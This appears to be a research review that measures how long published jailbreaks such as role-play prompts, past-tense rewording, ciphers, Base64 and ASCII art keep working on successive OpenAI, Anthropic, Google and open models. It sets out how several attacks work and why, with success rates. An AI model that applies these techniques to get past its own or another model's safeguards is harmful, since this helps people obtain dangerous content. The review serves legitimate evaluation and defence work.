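|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 85.6% | 75.0% | 71.3% |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 43.8% | 63.7% | 61.3% |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | 75.0% | 76.9% | 71.3% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 79.4% | 50.0% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 66.2% | 45.0% | 30.6% |
| GPT-4, January 2024 | 46.3% | 31.9% | 21.3% |
| GPT-4, April 2024 | 86.3% | 36.6% | 28.1% |
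| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 78.1% | 89.4% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 54.4% | 78.1% | 72.5% |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 45.0% | 77.5% | 65.0% |

GPT-3.5 became more resistant in November 2023 but lost nearly all of the improvement two months later. GPT-4 became more resistant to all three attacks until January 2024, but its April version was more vulnerable to template mutation than its June 2023 version. Only GPT-4o improved or stayed the same with every release.

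The GPT-3.5 rows agree with what Chu and colleagues saw. The effectiveness of the two rewriting attacks barely changed between the June 2023 and January 2024 snapshots. However, the two studies share researchers, questions and a judge, so they do not confirm each other independently. OpenAI's "gpt-3.5-turbo" alias went straight from the June snapshot to the January one, so users received the November version, which resisted these attacks best, only if they requested it by its dated name.

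The November snapshot was also much worse at ordinary work. When Liu and colleagues asked it to label film reviews as positive or negative, without giving it examples, it was right 19% of the time, compared with 87% for the June snapshot and 74% for the January one. OpenAI had announced new safety systems at about the time of the November release, and Liu and colleagues suspect that these caused the drop. To test whether safety training could have this effect, they trained Qwen2, an open model from Alibaba, on about 20,000 safety examples. Its refusals under the search-tree attack rose from 16% to 91%, and its accuracy on the film reviews fell from 84% to 52%. This makes a trade-off between safety and accuracy plausible, but it doesn't show what OpenAI did. If OpenAI partly retreated in January because the model had become less useful to ordinary users, then a published attack can recover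 without being improved.

### From dated tests to a lifespan

An attack's lifespan is the time between its publication and the point at which it stops working. Researchers almost never observe that point directly, so a lifespan is usually a range. Suppose that an attack appears on date $P$, works at a test on date $t_1$, and fails at the next test on date $t_2$. It stopped working somewhere between the two tests, and its lifespan $L$ satisfies

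$$t_1 - P \le L \le t_2 - P$$

If it still works at the last test, on date $t_n$, then all anyone knows is a minimum:

$$L \ge t_n - P$$

The three prompts that still succeeded on more than 80% of attempts in November 2023 belong to this second case. Leaving such prompts out, or treating the last test as the date they stopped working, would underestimate how long jailbreaks last.

Testing more often gives a narrower range for how long a jailbreak lasted. A prompt posted on 1 March 2023 that worked on the June snapshot but failed on the November one lasted between 104 and 250 days. Testing every two weeks would have narrowed that range to at most 14 days.

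The role-play prompt that Chen and colleagues used allows a fuller calculation, because Chu and colleagues tested the same one. The website it came from collected its prompts between February and May 2023, according to Shen and colleagues, so the latest possible publication date is 31 May and the earliest is 1 February. The prompt worked on 96% of questions to the June snapshot. The alias pointed to that snapshot until 16 February 2024, and after the switch the role-play prompts effectively stopped working. Counting from each end of the publication window gives

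$$261 \text{ days} \le L \le 380 \text{ days}$$

or roughly nine to twelve and a half months. In this case the uncertainty comes from the publication date, since OpenAI's switch supplies the other date exactly.

That figure applies to people who called the alias. Most of the popular prompts already failed on the snapshot of 6 November, 102 days before the alias changed, so a developer who had switched to that snapshot by name would have seen a shorter lifespan. Anyone who kept calling the June snapshot could use the prompts for as long as OpenAI offered it. A prompt's lifespan on GPT-3.5 therefore depends on which model name was called, and studies should report that name.

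The calculation also needs a rule for when an attack has failed. On GPT-4, the success rate of the same role-play prompt fell to 31% in June 2023, a large drop but still about six times the rate for direct requests. Chu and colleagues later measured 62% for this prompt on what was apparently the same GPT-4 snapshot, but their questions were easier. GPT-4 answered 38% of them when asked directly, compared with 5% of Chen and colleagues' questions. The prompt added 26 points to the direct-request rate in Chen and colleagues' study and 24 in Chu and colleagues'. Two studies are too few to show that this difference is always stable, but it is a better basis than the raw rate for deciding whether an attack has failed. By that standard, the prompt had weakened on GPT-4 by June 2023 but still worked.

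Finally, the formulas assume that an attack stops working only once. The January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 and the April 2024 version of GPT-4 show that success can fall and rise again. An attack that failed one test may need retesting on the next release.

### How far the record reaches

Most of the prompts in these studies are not transformations. A role-play prompt leaves the harmful request in plain words and surrounds it with a story and a list of rules, which people copy from one another. The role-play prompts that Chu and colleagues tested averaged 677 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), compared with 38 for a question in Zulu. A developer can recognise a long shared text far more easily than a method that produces a different short text for every request, so the speed at which role-play prompts faded is a poor guide to how quickly ciphers, translations or rewording would fade.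 Only Chu and colleagues' two-week series includes ciphers and translation, and it covers a single change of GPT-3.5. Among the snapshot studies, the closest to a transformation is Takemoto's rewording attack, which did not fade in 2023.

The evidence also covers few products, since four of the five studies followed only OpenAI's models over time. The fifth, by Liu and colleagues, added Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, whose newer versions did not reliably resist jailbreaks better. But those are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters. None of the five tested successive versions of Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, so the GPT-3.5 figures may reflect one company's practices in one year. Researchers can't easily fill these gaps because developers retire old snapshots.

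The evidence is much thinner for models released in 2025 and 2026. None of these studies follows a commercial model released after November 2024. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen3, from 2025, and found that the smallest version they tested resisted the automated attacks better than its predecessors, while the 32-billion-parameter version resisted them less well. OpenAI's more recent comparison of its own successive models does not track any published method from its publication onwards. Other researchers may have run such a series on newer commercial models, but without one, the nine to twelve and a half months that a popular prompt lasted on GPT-3.5 cannot be used to predict how long an attack published today will last.

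## Does past-tense rewording still work?

Past-tense rewording still worked on GPT-4o at least sixteen months after Andriushchenko and Flammarion published it in July 2024. It also worked on OpenAI's first reasoning models, which came out two months after the paper. There is little evidence on later text models. Published results put the success rate on GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, between zero and about 70%, and nobody seems to have published a test on a text model released in 2026. The only study so far of the attack on image generators gives conflicting figures.

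### The original test

Andriushchenko and Flammarion used the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, which cover ten kinds of harm based on OpenAI's usage policy. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote each request up to twenty times as a question about the past, and the target model answered each version separately. The success rates below are the percentage of requests that succeeded within twenty attempts.

Three judges scored the replies. GPT-4 rated each one from 1 to 10, where 10 meant that it fully carried out the harmful request. Llama-3 70B was instructed to count a reply as a jailbreak only if it was harmful and gave specific details. The third judge was a rule that checked for stock refusal phrases. GPT-4 also judged the replies to the direct requests and future-tense rewordings in the table.

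| Model | Direct request | Past tense, GPT-4 judge | Past tense, Llama-3 70B judge | Past tense, refusal-phrase rule | Future tense, GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 9% | 32% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% | 61% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 47% | 73% | 25% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 74% | 51% | 68% | 59% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6% | 82% | 41% | 70% | 39% |
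| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 66% | 80% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 56% | 79% | 94% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 50% | 77% | 45% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 50% | 82% | 56% |

With Llama-3 70B as the judge, every past-tense success rate is 17 to 42 points lower than with GPT-4. Llama-3 70B's instructions require specific details, so many of the replies that GPT-4 counted as successes were probably vague. The refusal-phrase rule mostly agrees more closely with GPT-4, but it counts 34% of GPT-4o mini's replies to direct requests as successes, while the other two judges count 1%. The rule's past-tense success rates therefore include some replies that neither refused nor helped.

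Llama-3 8B was the most resistant model under all three judges, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. However, Andriushchenko and Flammarion gave Llama a system prompt (instructions placed before the user's message) telling it to avoid harmful answers, while the other models had their default prompts. Llama's 27% therefore reflects both the model and the added prompt.

The attack succeeded more often on GPT-4o than on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo when GPT-4 or Llama-3 70B judged the responses, but the refusal-phrase rule put the success rate at 73% for both models. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion allowed 100 attempts per request, the attack succeeded against GPT-4o on all 50 requests they had taken from AdvBench.

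Andriushchenko and Flammarion think the attack failed more often on harassment, disinformation and sexual content because such requests contain telltale words that often trigger a refusal on their own, whatever the tense. The attack also worked less well on very specific tasks, such as writing a poem that glorifies a particular event, and worked best when general knowledge was enough to answer.

### Why the past and not the future

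Andriushchenko and Flammarion repeated the experiment with future-tense rewordings to find out whether any change of tense would work. With GPT-4 as the judge, these were less effective than past-tense rewordings on all ten models, although on most they still did far better than direct requests. The exception is R2D2, where the other two judges scored the future tense higher than the past. Anyone re-running this experiment should look for the future-tense instructions in the published code, because the paper's appendix prints the past-tense ones instead.

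Andriushchenko and Flammarion offer two explanations. The harmful requests that developers use to teach refusal may be about the future or hypothetical events more often than about the past. Alternatively, models may treat a question about the past as harmless history and a question about the future as a plan.

The gap between past and future tense varies a lot between models, which favours the first explanation. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-3.5 Turbo each complied with 74% of past-tense requests, but Gemma complied with 59% of future-tense requests and GPT-3.5 Turbo with 25%. If models in general treated history as harmless, the two gaps should have been closer. But the explanations are hard to separate, because a model could also learn from its training examples that questions about history are harmless. The second explanation fits the o1 models' reasoning summaries, in which the model sometimes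 noted the possible harm and then answered the question as history.

### The first reasoning models

OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024 and reported that their reasoning substantially improved results on its hardest jailbreak tests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion added both models to a later version of their paper, which was the first to test the attack on successor models.

Whether o1-preview resisted the attack better than GPT-4o depends on the judge. The attack's success rate fell from 88% on GPT-4o to 78% on o1-preview with GPT-4 as the judge, and from 65% to 50% with Llama-3 70B, but rose from 73% to 82% with the refusal-phrase rule. With 100 requests, the ten-point fall under the GPT-4 judge could be due to chance.

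The replies themselves are better evidence that o1 had improved. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that many of the "successful" ones were less useful to an attacker. For example, the model might give general advice on writing the requested article without writing it, and it did not always produce a detailed recipe. They add that some of these replies would not count as jailbreaks under the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. This fits the judges' disagreement, because a judge that requires specific details should be the one whose measured success rate falls when replies become less detailed.

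Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the reasoning acts as a kind of output filter, because the model can withhold material at the natural break between thinking and answering. The o1 models therefore gave less informative answers when the attack worked, but it still worked on most requests. They conclude that researchers should assess how useful jailbroken answers are with more nuance than usual.

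The input filter in front of o1 blocked 27% of past-tense requests on average, so an attacker making twenty attempts could expect about fifteen to reach the model. The filter probably blocked some topics more than others, so this number would vary by request. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not try to get past the filter and did not know how it worked.

### GPT-4o more than a year later

The clearest later figure comes from Fang and colleagues, whose rebuilt version of the attack succeeded on 83.9% of requests to GPT-4o, compared with the published 88%. They used the same benchmark and again used GPT-4 as the judge. One of the models they used to rebuild attacks, Gemini 3 Pro, came out in November 2025, so the re-run took place at least sixteen months after the attack became public.

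The close agreement is partly due to a repair. Past-tense rewording was one of the six attacks that Fang and colleagues repaired a second time, so its first rebuilt version must have scored below 78%. Stopping at that version would have made GPT-4o look more resistant than it was. But the repair also moved the result towards the figure it was meant to check, so 83.9% is not a fully independent measurement. It is also not a simple share of 100 requests, which would be a whole number.

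A small check by Fang and colleagues supports the rebuilt version. They ran it and the original code on the same three requests. Both succeeded on the requests about spyware and explosives, and both failed on a speech against an ethnic group after all twenty attempts. On the explosives request, the original needed one attempt and the rebuilt version needed three. As they say in their conference slides, this is a spot check, and three requests can show that the retry procedure works the same way but not that the success rates match.

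What the 83.9% says about OpenAI's updates depends on which GPT-4o they tested, and they give no snapshot. The original result almost certainly belongs to the May 2024 snapshot, since OpenAI had released no other by July. There are two possibilities:

- If the re-run used the May snapshot too, it shows only that a model with frozen weights kept its weakness. That is what one would expect unless OpenAI had added a filter that recognised the attack.
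- If it used the August or November snapshot, at least one update of GPT-4o had left a widely reported attack working about as well as before. This would be much stronger evidence that OpenAI had not fixed it.

Under either reading, a customer who called GPT-4o in late 2025 could still use an attack that had been public for more than a year. The popular role-play prompt worked on GPT-3.5 for nine to twelve and a half months, but that period ends on the day OpenAI moved the alias to another snapshot. If Fang and colleagues tested the May snapshot, OpenAI had made no comparable change to GPT-4o. The difference in lifespan might then reflect how long OpenAI keeps old models available rather than which attack is harder to fix.

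### Newer text models

Fang and colleagues also ran the attack, along with the 29 other attacks they had rebuilt, on ten models under one set of conditions. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They took the requests from AdvBench and used GPT-4o as the judge. Both differ from the original test, so the results can't be compared directly with the original table.

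Their written analysis gives averages for groups of attacks, which put limits on the past-tense result for some models. One group consists of the five attacks that generate several independent versions of a request and keep any that works. Past-tense rewording belongs to it. The group's average on GPT-5.1 was 50.9%, and two of the other attacks in it reached 94% and 90%. The remaining three, including past-tense rewording, therefore had to share

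$$5 \times 50.9 - 94 - 90 = 70.5$$

percentage points between them. Past-tense rewording can have scored at most about 70% on GPT-5.1, and it would have reached that only if the other two had failed on every request. If the three had done equally well, each would have scored about 24%. A success rate well below GPT-4o's is therefore likely, but the averages alone cannot show how far below.

None of the 30 attacks scored below 50% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, so past-tense rewording still worked on at least half the requests. Only five of the 30 reached 20% on GPT-OSS-120B, so past-tense rewording probably scored low on that model. The averages don't usefully narrow the range of possible past-tense scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

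Across all ten models, the three attacks that reword a request in ordinary language had an average success rate of 39.3%, the lowest of any class. That average covers several old models and two other attacks, so it is weak evidence of how well past-tense rewording works on a recent model. But it does suggest that rewording was not the most effective approach by the time of these tests, even though it had worked well on GPT-4o.

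*JailMeter* also re-ran the past-tense attack, on four Llama and eight GPT models. Overall, success rates fell from older to newer models, most clearly within one family. But three features of the test would lower the past-tense figure on any model:

- Each of the 60 questions got a single rewording, which the team then sent to all the models. The fair comparison on GPT-4o is therefore with the 57% that Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured after one attempt.
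- Only ten of the questions ask for help with illegal acts. The others are about harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, and the original attack did worse on harassment and sexual content.
- The judge counts a reply as a success only if it fully answers the original question.

The third feature matters particularly for this attack. *JailMeter* reports that methods which restate or break up a request often score far below the results in their original papers, because the new prompt drifts from the original request. Past-tense rewording also restates the request. If someone asks for instructions and the model describes how people used to do the thing, the reply may pass a lenient judge but fail a strict one. A low past-tense score in this test would therefore not show that OpenAI had fixed the weakness.

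A developer could fix this weakness fairly easily, since Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiment showed that fine-tuning on a few hundred examples can teach a model to refuse these requests. Newer models may well have had such training. But there seems to be no published past-tense result for any text model released in 2026, or for any of Google's commercial Gemini chat models. The only Google model the original paper tested was Gemma-2 9B, a small open model. The latest Anthropic model with a published result is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025.

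### Image generators

The most recent models with past-tense results are image generators. *A Simple Adaptive Past-Tense Attack for Jailbreaking Multimodal* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) tested the attack with 100 JailbreakBench requests on Google's Gemini image model Nano Banana Pro, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and the older open-weight model Stable Diffusion XL. GPT-4o judged the results.

Mukhopadhyay compared plain past-tense and future-tense rewording with an adaptive attack. The adaptive attack strengthens the historical framing when a model refuses and asks for something more harmful when the model complies. Each method had a budget of two, four, six or eight steps per request. The table shows the adaptive attack's success rates from the abstract, followed by those from the detailed results for the eight-step budget.

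| Model | Adaptive, abstract | Adaptive, 8 steps | Past tense only, 8 steps | Future tense only, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 83% | 69% | 57% | 30% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 67% | 56% | 41% | 20% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 100% | 88% | 71% | 40% |

The abstract's figures are 11 to 14 points higher than the best in the detailed results, and the paper doesn't explain why. A chart gives a third set, with averages over the three models of 33.8% for past-tense rewording and 62.3% for the adaptive attack, which match none of the four budgets. In a comparison with other attacks, Mukhopadhyay lists 71% on Stable Diffusion XL as the result of a single past-tense query, but in the main results the rate is 41% after two steps and reaches 71% only after eight.

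The breakdown by type of harm raises a further doubt. For malware and hacking, the adaptive attack's success rates on the three models are 71%, 49% and 38%, which would take at least 45 requests to produce. The same calculation gives at least 36 requests for sexual content and 35 for violence. These three of the nine categories would therefore need at least 116 requests, but the whole test had 100. The percentages cannot be simple shares of the requests, with each one counted once.

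The detailed results are the more cautious choice, but they are also best read as rough estimates. The abstract and the detailed results rank the models in the same order, with GPT-Image-2 the most resistant and Stable Diffusion XL the least. Past-tense rewording worked better than future-tense rewording on all three models at every budget, as it generally did on text models.

The results also lack a baseline, because Mukhopadhyay gives no success rates for direct requests. This matters most for Stable Diffusion XL. Mukhopadhyay says its main safeguard is a classifier that checks the finished picture, not the prompt. If so, the past tense doesn't bypass a refusal, and direct requests might have worked as often. Future-tense requests did score 31 points lower, but the wording may have changed what the pictures showed rather than whether the model refused.

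The image model's 41% success rate and the text model's 88% measure different kinds of harm as well as different models. Mukhopadhyay obtained fabricated news stories, hateful images and forged documents, where the picture itself does the harm. When requests sought instructions, the images did not consistently contain detailed steps, although some hacking requests produced informative flowcharts.

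One of Mukhopadhyay's side experiments is also relevant to the text results. A program that only changed the verbs to the past tense did substantially worse than a language model that rewrote the whole request. The historical framing therefore seems to matter as well as the grammar, so a re-test that changes only the verbs could underestimate the attack. Mukhopadhyay notified the companies' safety teams before submitting the paper, but had no confirmation of a fix when writing it.

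## What happened to ciphers, encodings and ASCII art?

Fixed ciphers and encodings now almost never work on their own against the two recent Anthropic models tested in a large 2026 study. Fewer than two in a thousand attempts succeeded using the study's six fixed disguises, which included Base64 and character ciphers. The decline is recent. In 2023 and 2024, more capable models were often more vulnerable because weaker models could not read the disguised requests. ASCII art has been studied less, and nobody seems to have published a re-test devoted to it on models released in 2025 or 2026.

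### The original results

Wei and colleagues found that Base64 worked on models from two developers, with success rates of 34% on GPT-4 and 38% on Claude v1.3, which had refused every direct request.

They also tested the two halves of the attack separately on GPT-4. Encoding only the request in Base64 succeeded 9% of the time, and asking in plain text for an encoded reply succeeded 6% of the time, neither much better than a direct request. Wei and colleagues think that the words a model has already written influence whether it goes on to refuse, and that encoding the reply weakens that influence. Base64 succeeded more often when combined with two tricks that set the model's helpfulness against its safety training, working on 56% of requests to GPT-4 and 66% of those to Claude.

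Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, tested a range of ciphers with a method called CipherChat. Each prompt introduced a cipher and gave three examples, in that cipher, of the assistant answering harmful requests. They tested the June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on 11 topics, with 199 requests per topic and one attempt per request. GPT-4 judged the replies, and its judgments matched human judgments 96.3% of the time on the topic of crime.

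The most effective English disguise was to write the text in ASCII codes, the numbers that computers use for letters. (ASCII art is a different disguise.) Averaged over the topics, GPT-4 gave harmful replies to 72.1% of these requests and GPT-3.5 Turbo to 23.7%. The table gives the results for crime. In a sample of 50, people counted a reply as "sensible" if they found it natural and relevant to the request, even if it was a refusal.

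| Disguise | GPT-3.5 Turbo, sensible | GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmful | GPT-4, sensible | GPT-4, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct request) | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Reversed alphabet | 0% | not measured | 24% | not measured |
| Morse code | 0% | not measured | 86% | 55.3% |
| Shifted alphabet | 0% | not measured | 94% | 73.4% |
| ASCII codes | 48% | 37.2% | 100% | 68.3% |
| Talk of a cipher, but plain English | 100% | 38.2% | 96% | 70.9% |

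Yuan and colleagues attribute these results to mismatched generalisation, as Wei and colleagues do for Base64. GPT-4 could not use a cipher that Yuan and colleagues made up by shuffling the alphabet, even after seeing more than ten examples. This suggests that in 2023 the attack depended on ciphers that were already common in the training text.

The ASCII-code attack on GPT-4 depended on the sample exchanges in the prompt. Its success rate was 68.3% with harmful examples, 6.5% with no examples and 2.0% with harmless ones. In plain English, with no mention of a cipher, the harmful examples produced harmful replies only 1.0% of the time, so the attack needed both the encoding and the examples. A re-test that encodes the request but leaves out the examples is testing a weaker attack and could produce a lower success rate even on the same model.

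In the last row of the table, the prompt talked about communicating in a cipher, but the request and the examples were in plain English. This attack still worked on GPT-4 about as well as the real ciphers. When Yuan and colleagues replaced the mention of a cipher with a mention of English, the success rate fell from 70.9% to 1.0%. Some of the real ciphers' effect may therefore have come from how the prompt framed the conversation and not from the unreadable text.

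ASCII art works differently, because most of the request stays readable. *ArtPrompt* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) replaced only the words likely to trigger a refusal with ASCII pictures of those words. The paper tested this attack on five models, using 50 AdvBench requests chosen to avoid duplicates. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5 for harm, and only a 5 counted as a success. The paper also tested how well each model read ASCII art, using thousands of pictures of single letters and digits.

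| Model | Characters read correctly | Direct request | Best single font | Any font | Any font, not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13.5% | 0% | 72% | 78% | 92% |
| GPT-4 | 25.2% | 0% | 16% | 32% | 98% |
| Claude 2 | 11.2% | 0% | 20% | 52% | 60% |
| Gemini Pro | 13.0% | 6% | 60% | 76% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.0% | 0% | 14% | 20% | 68% |

The average success rate was 36% with one font and 52% when the attacker could use any font, which probably means several attempts per request.

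None of the models read ASCII art well. On pictures of two to four characters, GPT-4 read the whole sequence correctly 3.3% of the time. Jiang and colleagues argue that the attack works because of this weakness. The picture hides the word that would trigger a refusal, and the model can often guess that word from the rest of the sentence. Llama 2 7B's results fit this explanation well. It identified fewer characters than random guessing would (1 in 36, or 2.8%) and still gave fully harmful answers to 20% of requests.

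GPT-4's results show that guessing has limits. It refused only 2% of the requests, but just 32% of its replies were fully harmful. Many of the others were presumably about the wrong thing or too vague to help, although the paper's scores don't separate the two.

### Reading a request and refusing it

A disguised request succeeds only if the model can work out what it means and then answers it. If $r$ is the share of disguised requests that the model can read, and $a$ is the share of those that it answers harmfully, then

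$$\text{ASR} = r \times a$$

As models become more capable, $r$ rises, which creates the weakness. But $a$ can fall, because a model that reads a cipher as easily as plain English may notice that it would normally refuse the request.

In Yuan and colleagues' results, the difference between the two GPT models came almost entirely from GPT-4 understanding twice as many of the requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave sensible replies to 48% of the crime requests in ASCII codes and harmful replies to 37.2%, so $a$ was about 78%. For GPT-4, the same calculation gives 68%. The figure for GPT-3.5 Turbo is rough, because the 48% comes from only 50 replies, but nothing here suggests that GPT-4 was more likely to give a harmful reply to a request it understood.

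In 2023, however, one model could already read a cipher and refuse the request. Yuan and colleagues also tried their ciphers on Claude 2, Llama 2 and other models, most of which could not read any real cipher. Claude 2 gave sensible replies to 96% of the requests in ASCII codes, and none of its replies was harmful. The percentages suggest a sample of 50, so the true rate of harmful replies could have been as high as 6%, still far below GPT-4's 68.3%. Both models could read the codes and were about the same age, yet only Claude 2 refused. The ability to read a cipher therefore makes refusal possible, but whether a model refuses depends on how its developer trained it. Base64 had succeeded on 38% of requests to the earlier Claude v1.3, but the attacks differ too much to conclude that Anthropic had fixed the weakness in between.

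Jiang and colleagues tested directly whether a model's ability to read ASCII art affects how often it refuses. They trained GPT-3.5 on pictures of characters, which raised its reading score from about 10% to 72%. The share of attacks that got a fully harmful reply fell from 72% to 64%. They take this as a sign that such training could reduce the weakness, but the fall is only four requests out of 50 and could easily be chance. A large drop would have been surprising, because the training taught the model to read ASCII art but not to refuse what it read.

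Stacking the letters vertically made the pictures harder to read and lowered the average success rate from 52% to 31%. So the attack did depend partly on models reading the ASCII art, even though they could also guess. *ASCII Attack* (2026), which presents an attack that doesn't require the model to read a hidden word, also interprets Llama 2's low score as a sign that the model had trouble recognizing the art.

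### Re-tests on the models of 2024 and 2025

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest re-test of ciphers that year in *SORRY-Bench*, a benchmark of 440 unsafe requests spread evenly over 44 topics. They rewrote each request in 20 ways, four of them encodings, and sent the results to eight models. A small model that they had trained on human labels classified the replies, counting a reply as compliance only if it gave substantial help and counting nonsense as refusal. The table shows the share of requests each model complied with, calculated from the published differences.

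| Model | Direct request | ASCII codes | Shifted alphabet | Morse code | Reversed alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 30% | 42% | 46% | 10% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024) | 16% | 1% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3 8B | 22% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 35% | 3% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 7B | 18% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 35% | 1% | 3% | 5% | 1% |
| Mistral 7B | 67% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
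| OpenChat 3.5 | 68% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The direct rates are high because some topics, such as legal advice, are ones that many developers allow.

Mistral 7B and OpenChat look almost perfectly safe under every encoding, yet they complied with two-thirds of the direct requests. Xie and colleagues found that most of the models could not understand the encoded requests or carry them out, and often replied with nonsense. In the spring of 2024, GPT-4o was the best model in the test and the only one these ciphers worked on. It complied more often with two of the encodings than with plain English, and with 440 requests, rises of 12 and 16 points are too large to be chance.

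This confirms Wei and colleagues' guess that a later model would be able to follow a simple letter-shifting cipher. GPT-4 had given unclear replies to 62% of their requests in one such cipher. But the prompt also matters. When Yuan and colleagues explained a similar cipher to GPT-4 and gave examples, it replied sensibly to 94% of requests.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's results show how easily a failure to read encoded requests can be mistaken for a safety fix. Its June 2023 snapshot gave harmful replies to 37.2% of Yuan and colleagues' crime requests in ASCII codes, while its January 2024 snapshot complied with 1% of Xie and colleagues' requests. Chu and colleagues also saw most of their attacks weaken on the January snapshot. These results don't establish that OpenAI trained the model to refuse encoded requests. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo could hardly produce a valid reply in ASCII codes without Yuan and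 colleagues' examples, so different prompts might explain the whole gap between 37.2% and 1%.

By 2025, the leading models could read simple ciphers fluently, but this did not always make them safe. *Three Minds, One Legend* (2025) tested o4-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released that April. The model decoded more than 97% of the text in every cipher but one, where it decoded 45%. With that cipher excluded, 1,287 of 1,583 harmful requests (81.3%) got through in at least one of the others. This figure overstates the success of a typical cipher, because it counts a request if any cipher worked. Only 469 requests (29.6%) got through in three or more ciphers. Even so, a model with $r$ close to 1 answered most of the requests in at least one cipher, so being able to read them did not reliably lead it to refuse.

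In one experiment, *MetaCipher* (2025) found that models were more likely to detect and refuse requests in very simple ciphers, and that they misread requests in very complicated ones. If this pattern is general, a more capable model would catch the ciphers that used to fool it but become vulnerable to harder ones it previously could not follow. Re-running only the old ciphers would miss the new vulnerability. Reasoning models, except one from DeepSeek, resisted better than models that answer directly, but none resisted completely.

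*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) is a broader comparison of 19 published attacks on six models, but it does not include Base64, CipherChat or ArtPrompt. The closest attacks it tested disguise the request in other ways, and each had 36 attempts at each of 100 requests. Direct requests had the same number of attempts, which makes them a fair baseline. These direct requests succeeded 8% of the time on GPT-4o (the August 2024 snapshot) and 6% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025), counting each of the 100 requests once.

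Apart from translation, the disguise most like a cipher was scrambling the order of letters or words. It succeeded on 80% of requests to GPT-4o and none to Claude Sonnet 4, which did answer some requests when Luo and Han asked plainly. Claude Sonnet 4 may have learned to treat scrambled text as suspicious, or it may have failed to unscramble the requests, since Luo and Han had turned its reasoning off. Scrambling harmless requests would have helped distinguish these explanations, but Luo and Han didn't test any.

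The other disguises in the group keep the request readable but hide it inside a larger task. They succeeded on 97% to 98% of requests to GPT-4o and 24% to 60% of those to Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Sonnet 4 is the newer model, but it comes from a different developer, so the comparison doesn't show how either company's models changed over time. Luo and Han also tried the strongest commercial models in pilot runs but left them out of the study, partly because the companies' safety mechanisms had reduced success rates to nearly zero.

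### Almost no successes in 94,000 attempts

The best evidence on models from 2026 comes from *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026). Franco, of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with 7,826 harmful requests. One part of the study put the requests through six fixed transformations: Base64, character ciphers, splitting the request into pieces, adding examples, role-play, and framing the request as an encyclopaedia article. An automatic scorer flagged possible successes, which counted only if at least four of five judge models from different developers voted for them.

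Opus 4.8 gave harmful replies to 80 of 46,956 attempts (0.17%), and Fable 5 gave them to 17 of 46,956 (0.04%). The study did not test Fable 5.1, its newest model, on this pool.

These are results for the whole pool, and Franco gives no separate figure for ciphers. Still, the totals limit how well any one transformation can have done. The number of attempts is exactly six times the number of requests, which implies one attempt per request with each transformation. If all 80 successes on Opus 4.8 had come from a single transformation, its success rate would have been

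$$\frac{80}{7{,}826} \approx 1.0\%$$

and the same calculation for Fable 5 gives 0.2%. So Base64 succeeded on at most about 1% of requests to Opus 4.8, compared with 34% of Wei and colleagues' requests to GPT-4 in 2023. The requests, the judges and the developers differ, but no plausible difference in judging would turn a third into a hundredth.

The panel saw only the replies that the scorer had flagged, so it could have missed some successes. If the scorer could not read an encoded reply, for example, the panel would never have seen it. Franco checked a sample from these runs by hand, though.

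Franco concludes that safety training has largely closed these well-known holes. That is the most likely explanation, and the result is the clearest sign that a model's tendency to refuse now matters more than its ability to read the disguised text. Opus 4.8 could almost certainly read Base64, since GPT-4 could three years earlier. But the study doesn't show that training was the only cause. In its other attacks, Fable 5 returned an empty reply to 44% of attempts, and an empty reply can never count as harmful. Some of these empty replies could come from a separate filter. If Fable 5 returned them as often with the fixed transformations, that would also explain part of its lead over Opus 4.8.

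The result holds only for transformations that the attacker applies once and does not adjust. Franco's adaptive attacks, which reword a request after a refusal, succeeded far more often on the same models. Attackers also still use ciphers, sometimes combined with other techniques, as in many of the jailbreaks collected for *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that cipher attacks are still feasible on some leading models from 2025 and 2026.

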